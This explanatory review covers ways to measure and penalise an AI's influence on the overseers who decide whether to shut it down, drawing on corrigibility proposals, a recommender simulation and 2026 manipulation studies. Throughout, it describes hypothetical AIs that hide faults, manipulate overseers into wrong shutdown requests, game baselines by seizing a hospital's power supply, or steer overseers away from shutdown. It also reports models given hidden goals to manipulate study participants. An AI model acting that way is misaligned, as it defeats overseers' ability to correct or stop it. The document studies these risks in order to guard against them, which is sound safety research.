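Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability by three requirements, none of which measures the AI's influence. The AI must be obedient, meaning it shuts down whenever the human asks. It must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning she asks for a shutdown whenever, given her information, she would expect to do better with one. And it must be cautious, meaning the expected result of shutting it down is no worse than a neutral level, which they set at zero.

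The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation and others don't. One version leaves the user's judgment alone and does as she asks. A second version manipulates her into making the wrong request and then does the opposite, so it still stops when she would want it to.

A test that checked only whether the chatbot stops at the right time would pass both versions. The second fails shutdown instructability because the chatbot disobeys the user. If her values change and she simply wants the chatbot to do as she says, she gets a benefit of −1 from the second version, compared with 0 if it shuts down.

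Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

The definition of vigilance handles silence better than the baselines do, because its expectations are based on how the AI really behaves, not on how the overseer thinks it behaves. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious fault is 30%, and silence from an honest AI lowers it to about 4%. Suppose continuing is worth −100 if there is a fault and 10 if there isn't, a shutdown is worth 0, and the overseer lets the project continue if she hears nothing.

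If the AI is honest, continuing after silence is worth about 5.5 points on average, so she is right to continue. If the AI hides every fault, the chance after silence is still 30%, and continuing is worth

0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23

The overseer should ask for a shutdown but doesn't, so this AI fails to ensure vigilance. It would have received no penalty under the inaction and stepwise baselines, because it took no action, as both baselines assume.

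However, an overseer may request more shutdowns than she needs and still count as vigilant, so an AI that frightens her with an invented fault can satisfy the definition. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI might manipulate an overseer into being vigilant, or cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. The definition allows this as long as letting the AI continue is better for her overall.

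Vigilance does compare continuing with shutting down, and an AI can change the value of shutting down. Suppose an overseer expects −23 from continuing. If the AI takes over a hospital's power supply, so that a shutdown would be worth −200, vigilance no longer requires the overseer to ask for a shutdown. This is a form of baseline gaming. The caution requirement prevents it by comparing the result of a shutdown with a fixed level, which the designers have to choose and the AI can't change.

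The larger difficulty is that both vigilance and caution refer to what is truly good for the human. Carey and Everitt note that if designers could write that down, they could build an AI to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations instead. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or designers could look for lies with interpretability tools, which examine an AI's internal workings. For caution, designers could use penalties based on attainable utility or future tasks. These penalties come from side-effect research and use their own baselines, but those baselines describe the AI's surroundings, not the overseer's view.

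### Ranking truthfulness above the task

Another way to avoid predicting her view is to check whether what the AI tells her is true. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes truthfulness one of five terms in an AI's objective. In order of priority, the AI should wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. Large gaps between the terms' weights are meant to stop the AI from trading a safety term for more task reward.

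The truthfulness term gives the AI +1 if every message it sends is true and −1 otherwise. The term compares the AI's messages with the world, so it needs no baseline for the overseer. But an AI that sends no messages also gets +1, as does one that mentions only reassuring facts. Nayebi proves that people benefit from the scheme on average, but the proof assumes a vigilant overseer, and therefore one who isn't misled by what the AI leaves out.

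A baseline returns in the low-impact term. It takes a set of other goals and compares how well the world is expected to serve them after the AI's action with how well it serves them according to the AI's current beliefs:

low-impact term = −(average over the other goals of |expected value now − expected value after the action|)

Nayebi describes this as a comparison with inaction, but defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the state at the start of each round. A stepwise-inaction baseline would instead be the state after one step in which the AI does nothing but the rest of the world continues. The two are equivalent if nothing else changes during the round. If a colleague's audit arrives during the round and affects one of the goals, Nayebi's baseline counts that effect against the AI too. The AI could then gain by blocking the audit, as long as doing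 so didn't violate a higher-ranked term.

A separate condition deals with gradual loss of human control. After each move, the expected loss must be no greater than it would be if the AI did nothing. This is a stepwise comparison, applied to the overseer's control instead of her opinion.

Steven Byrnes objects more generally to using low impact as a test for manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that good advice and manipulation can both change a person's goals, so both can have a large impact. In Nayebi's scheme, a true report that changed the overseer's plans could lose points for impact, while silence would satisfy the truthfulness term.

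### Can an indifferent AI explain anything well?

Byrnes also considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting. Path-specific objectives and causal indifference are ways to build something like this. Such an AI could know that overseers are stricter in the morning, as long as it didn't use this knowledge to schedule the meeting. Byrnes thinks the idea fits people's intuitions about manipulation well and "has a lot going for it".

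He rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover true and important things, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. He doesn't think an AI like the ones he studies, which would learn somewhat as a brain does, can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. He wants it to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer way to put things. An AI that does this is trying to change people's beliefs, which are closely connected to what they want.

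The path-specific score shows the problem. Suppose the overseer has a 20% chance of understanding a fault without any explanation, 30% with a muddled one and 80% with a clear one. If her understanding is the delicate state, the score treats both explanations as though the chance were 20%. The AI then has no reason to choose the clear one, and will choose the muddled one if it is quicker to write.

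Designers could treat only part of her mind as delicate, much as Farquhar and colleagues separated users' preferences from their loyalty. The AI would be rewarded for her understanding of the fault, but the reward would be calculated as if her decision about the project stayed at its default. The AI would then choose the clear explanation, even if that made her more likely to stop the project, and would gain nothing by talking her out of stopping it afterwards. Under the inaction baseline, rewarding her knowledge of the fault didn't remove the incentive to dissuade her.

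This works best for checkable facts, such as which component failed and how often. It is harder to apply to the question of whether the fault is serious enough to stop the project. An AI that cares whether the overseer understands the answer must care what she concludes, and her conclusion is almost the same thing as her decision. Byrnes's objection is strongest for questions of this kind, and these may also be the questions an overseer most needs help with.

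One comment on the post defines deception without requiring indifference. A speaker deceives a listener by using falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her wrong beliefs, on which she then acts to the speaker's advantage. An AI could try hard to make her understand something without deceiving her. The definition compares her beliefs with the facts, so it doesn't require predicting what she would have believed otherwise. But it covers only deception, and an AI could still influence her with fairly presented facts chosen for their emotional effect.

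Another commenter would let the overseer decide what counts as manipulation. She could instruct the AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to tell her about borderline cases so that she could rule on them. The AI could then care whether she understood, while she decided which methods of persuasion were acceptable.

The same commenter imagined an AI that partly wants to avoid manipulation and partly wants a future full of pink ponies, and thought the result might be a little manipulation and a lot of ponies. A third commenter expected severe manipulation. The AI might look for ways to win over its overseer that she would have called manipulation beforehand but wouldn't at the time. It might also steer her away from asking the question that would lead her to shut it down. The second commenter replied that an AI would not look for such methods if it was more strongly motivated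 to follow instructions, and that the overseer would have further chances to object. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers can give an AI that motivation.

Byrnes has a related worry that an AI could gradually shift the standards people judge it by. He says people should ideally judge an interaction beforehand, because someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards. An overseer would therefore apply the standards she held before the AI influenced her. Designers would then need a baseline for her idea of manipulation, though no longer for her opinion of the project.

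## What do experiments compare human decisions with?

An experiment on influence needs a comparison to report any result. In most experiments, the comparison affects only the reported number, but Carroll and colleagues also used it in training. In a 2022 simulation, an early test of this approach, they trained a recommender system against two baselines for its users' preferences.

### A recommender trained against two baselines

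Each simulated user's preferences, and each item on offer, pointed in some direction on a circle. An item was worth 1 to a user if it pointed the same way as her preferences, 0 if it was at right angles to them, and −1 if it pointed the opposite way. All the users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly if their preferences lay near 80 degrees, and less randomly still near 270. A user who chooses less randomly more often picks items she values, so a system that planned ahead could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those regions.

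The experimenters then trained a model to predict how users change. They had 10,000 records of users interacting with earlier recommenders. Each record covered ten steps and contained only the lists shown and the items chosen. They trained the model on 7,500 records and used the other 2,500 to check its predictions. In half of the records, the recommender mostly showed random items, so the training data included conditions close to the random baseline that the model would later have to predict. To do the same for overseers, developers would need records of many decisions that overseers made without the AI.

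Errors in this model could have hidden the effect of the baselines, so Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the systems with full access to the rules that governed the simulated users. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. Each row shows how the same chosen items score under the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had after random recommendations.

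| System | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural-shift preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The systems that plan ahead used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to maximise a long-run score. Without a penalty, such a system got the most engagement, but it changed its users so much that the items they chose would have had no value to them at the start. The items had negative value when judged by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

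The penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but the penalised system got less engagement than the unpenalised one that looked only one step ahead.

With the penalty, the chosen items were worth more by the users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). The deviation measure subtracts the first figure from the second without taking the absolute value, so it can be negative, and the system is then rewarded for serving initial preferences better than current ones. An AI that held users to their initial preferences could produce this pattern. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because it didn't test whether the system prevented changes that users would have made anyway.

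Carroll and colleagues write that they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, which they expect from a system that only minimises the distance from initial preferences. They therefore scored recommendations by all three valuations, weighted equally, and describe this as hedging their bets about how to value a change in someone's preferences. But a third of the score still depends on the user's initial preferences, so the combination weakens the incentive to preserve them without removing it. They also report no system trained against one baseline alone, so the results don't show how much each baseline contributed.

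The second baseline used random recommendations and was meant to approximate having no recommender, but the simulated users still had to pick something from every list and could not close the app. Carroll and colleagues note that adding a "choose nothing" option to each list would fix this. Random lists also shifted users towards the region near 80 degrees, while the system that planned ahead without a penalty drove them towards the other one. A random selection also depends on what is in the catalogue. In the simulation, the items were spread evenly around the circle, but if nine in ten videos on a real site were violent, a mostly violent feed would count as "natural".

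The experimenters then repeated the work using the learned model instead of the true rules. A penalised system trained on the model's simulated users did almost as well with the true ones, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The model was less accurate at measuring influence. For the unpenalised system that planned ahead, its estimate of the value by natural-shift preferences was 2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. A model of an overseer might similarly show which of two AIs influences her more but give a badly wrong estimate of the difference.

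Carroll and colleagues designed the setting that produced these results so that manipulation would be advantageous. They say this is not true of all real settings.

### Flip cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from the AI developer Google DeepMind, is the largest of the 2026 studies with a comparison group that used no AI. It covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again.

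About a third of the participants learned from flip cards. The others had at least five exchanges with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. One version of the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other was instructed only not to deceive.

The cards were one-sided too. In the health experiments, for example, participants saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other. The comparison condition therefore had no AI, but its information wasn't neutral. A model with an odds ratio of 1 had no more effect than the cards, but it may still have swayed many people.

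The next table shows how many participants strengthened a view they already leaned towards. To be counted, they had to move at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Flip cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
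| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |

The model strengthened the views of a larger share of people in health than in finance, even though the odds ratios suggest that it was very influential in finance and had almost no influence in health. The ratios differ so much because the health cards were far more effective than the finance cards. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between topics. They suggest that participants may have found the health cards more appealing because those cards were presented as reviews from focus groups, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

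The model also reversed some people's views. When it was instructed to manipulate, the odds that participants would cross the midpoint of the scale were 3.44 times as high as with the cards in finance, 2.10 times in policy and 1.42 times in health. The model had less effect on what people did with their money. The odds that participants would stake a bonus on their chosen investment were 1.52 times as high as with the cards, but donations to a policy campaign and purchases of a supplement did not rise significantly.

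This comparison misses any influence that the model shares with the cards. It can also count good teaching as influence. The researchers suggest that talking with the model may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. The comparison would count someone who changed her investment because she understood the funds better the same as someone who was tricked.

A smaller test in the same study included a comparison closer to an ordinary adviser. It used simulated participants and added a version of the model told only to help them reach a decision. A language model acting as judge found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of that version's responses, compared with 22.3% for the version with a hidden goal and 64.5% for the version told to manipulate. This resembles the suggestion, made in response to Harms, to use a typical performance of the task as the baseline. However, the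 test counted tactics and did not measure changes of mind. In the experiments with real people, the version told to manipulate used such tactics in 30.3% of its responses on public policy and the version with a hidden goal in 8.8%, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people's minds they changed.

### The first answer as the baseline

*CogManip* has no comparison group and uses an initial-state baseline. It tested 13 language models in 1,000 invented situations, such as choosing a savings product or planning a career. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user in all 13,000 conversations, each four exchanges long. The model under test received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses.

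Another copy of GPT-4o acted as judge. It scored 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10 and rated the user's resistance from 0, if she gave in completely, to 1, if she kept her independent judgment. When the researchers averaged the scores for each model and type of situation, resistance fell as the total score for tactics rose, with a correlation of −0.89.

That figure probably overstates how well the tactics would predict effects on real people. The judge gave both scores after reading the same transcript, including the model's private reasoning, so its score for the tactics may have affected its score for the user. The experimenters also told the simulated user that she had a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted her weaknesses, so some of the shift came from her instructions.

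The user's starting view is otherwise a reasonable baseline, since nobody else speaks to the user during the four exchanges. But the judge may count an improvement in the user's understanding as a shift. Its instructions say to look for changes in how the user understands the situation, perceives risk or reasons about the decision, and they make no exception for improvements. A user who learns from an honest adviser that a supposedly safe savings product can lose money should change in all three ways.

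The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with themselves under new instructions, either to respect the user's autonomy or to push for a particular outcome. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the user's resistance rose under the first instruction and fell under the second, but with GPT-5.4 it barely changed under either. Because the user has the same script in every version, this comparison shows the effect of changing the model's goal. It misses any influence the model has regardless of its goal.

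*The Hidden Puppet Master* also uses each person's first answer as the baseline, but its 1,035 participants were real people. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The AI had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial, in four of the six conditions. In half of the six conditions, it had personal information about the participant.

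The main outcome is the absolute size of the change in each rating. This counts ordinary inconsistency as influence, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Suppose half the participants would drift up by 5 points and the other half down by 5, whatever the AI told them. The average change would be zero, but the average absolute change would be 5. Subtracting the average absolute change in the conditions without a hidden incentive can correct for this, since those participants would drift too. But the result then measures only how much a hidden incentive adds to an ordinary conversation with an AI, and leaves out any effect of the ordinary conversation itself.

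### Human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

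This comparison shows a developer whether AI adds to the persuasion people already face, but it doesn't measure how many minds either side changed. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A measure based on the difference would then show no extra influence from the AI, even if both had changed people's views a lot.

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. Overseers often want an AI for that reason. If a colleague has time to describe one fault and the AI accurately describes ten, the effect of the other nine descriptions counts as extra influence when the AI is compared with the colleague.

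### One overseer, four comparisons

The choice of comparison can reverse the ranking of an honest AI and a dishonest one. The overseer, for example, starts with a 50% chance of stopping the project and would reach 70% without the AI. An honest report of the fault would bring her to 90%, and a false reassurance to 30%. A neutral summary of the evidence, including the fault, would also bring her to 90%. A colleague arguing for the same side as the AI would bring her to 85% if the AI were honest and 35% if it were dishonest.

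| Comparison | Influence of the honest report | Influence of the false reassurance | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting view | 40 points | 20 points | *CogManip*; *The Hidden Puppet Master*; one of the two baselines of Carroll and colleagues |
| No AI | 20 points | 40 points | The random recommender, approximately |
| Neutral information | 0 points | 60 points | The flip cards, if they had been balanced |
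| Another persuader | 5 points | 5 points | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*; in effect, the one-sided flip cards |

If we compare her decision with her starting view, the honest report appears to have twice as much influence as the lie. The two appear equally harmless if we instead compare her decision with the one she makes after hearing another persuader. A comparison with neutral information distinguishes them best, but someone must first find the fault and write a fair summary.

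### Participants are not overseers

None of these experiments measured influence on someone deciding whether to correct an AI or shut it down. The participants judged policies, investments, supplements and charitable appeals. Some statements in *The Hidden Puppet Master* were about AI, including whether it can provide emotional support, but rating them didn't give participants control over an AI.

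An overseer's situation differs from a study participant's in ways that could make her easier or harder to influence. She may know the subject well and have access to other evidence, but she may also have relied on the same AI for months. Using other people's decisions as her baseline is also risky. In the flip-card study, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Researchers can average over thousands of participants, but a project may have only one overseer, who makes the decision once.

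### Measuring influence and training against it

A poor baseline does less damage in an evaluation than in training. In an evaluation of a finished model, it gives developers a misleading number. Training the model on that number also rewards it for hiding evidence or reversing its own effects.

A model trained to maximise the resistance score in *CogManip* could do well by keeping users from learning anything that changed their minds, which is interference. If developers instead trained a model to keep its odds ratio close to 1 in the health experiments, it would have to strengthen the views of about 58% of participants, because the one-sided cards did. It would lose points for persuading fewer people, much as Harms's AI would lose points for failing to copy the influence of its imagined replacement.

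Offsetting could also return. In the flip-card experiments, participants gave their final view only after the conversation ended, so a model trained to leave that view unchanged could tell someone an important fact and then talk her out of acting on it. Even if no model is trained on the score, a developer who tests ten models and releases the one with the best score favours models that behave this way.

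These are predictions based on how the scores work. None of the studies named here reports a test of interference or offsetting in which the affected variable is a human belief or decision. The four from 2026 evaluate models but don't train them against the comparison.

A simulator like the one from 2022 could provide a first test. Experimenters could test for interference by having a friend introduce the simulated user to a new topic halfway through, then checking whether a system penalised for changes from her initial preferences steers her away from it. They could test for offsetting by rewarding the system once for introducing the topic in the friend's place, penalising any lasting difference from how her preferences would have shifted without the system, and checking whether it later undoes her interest.
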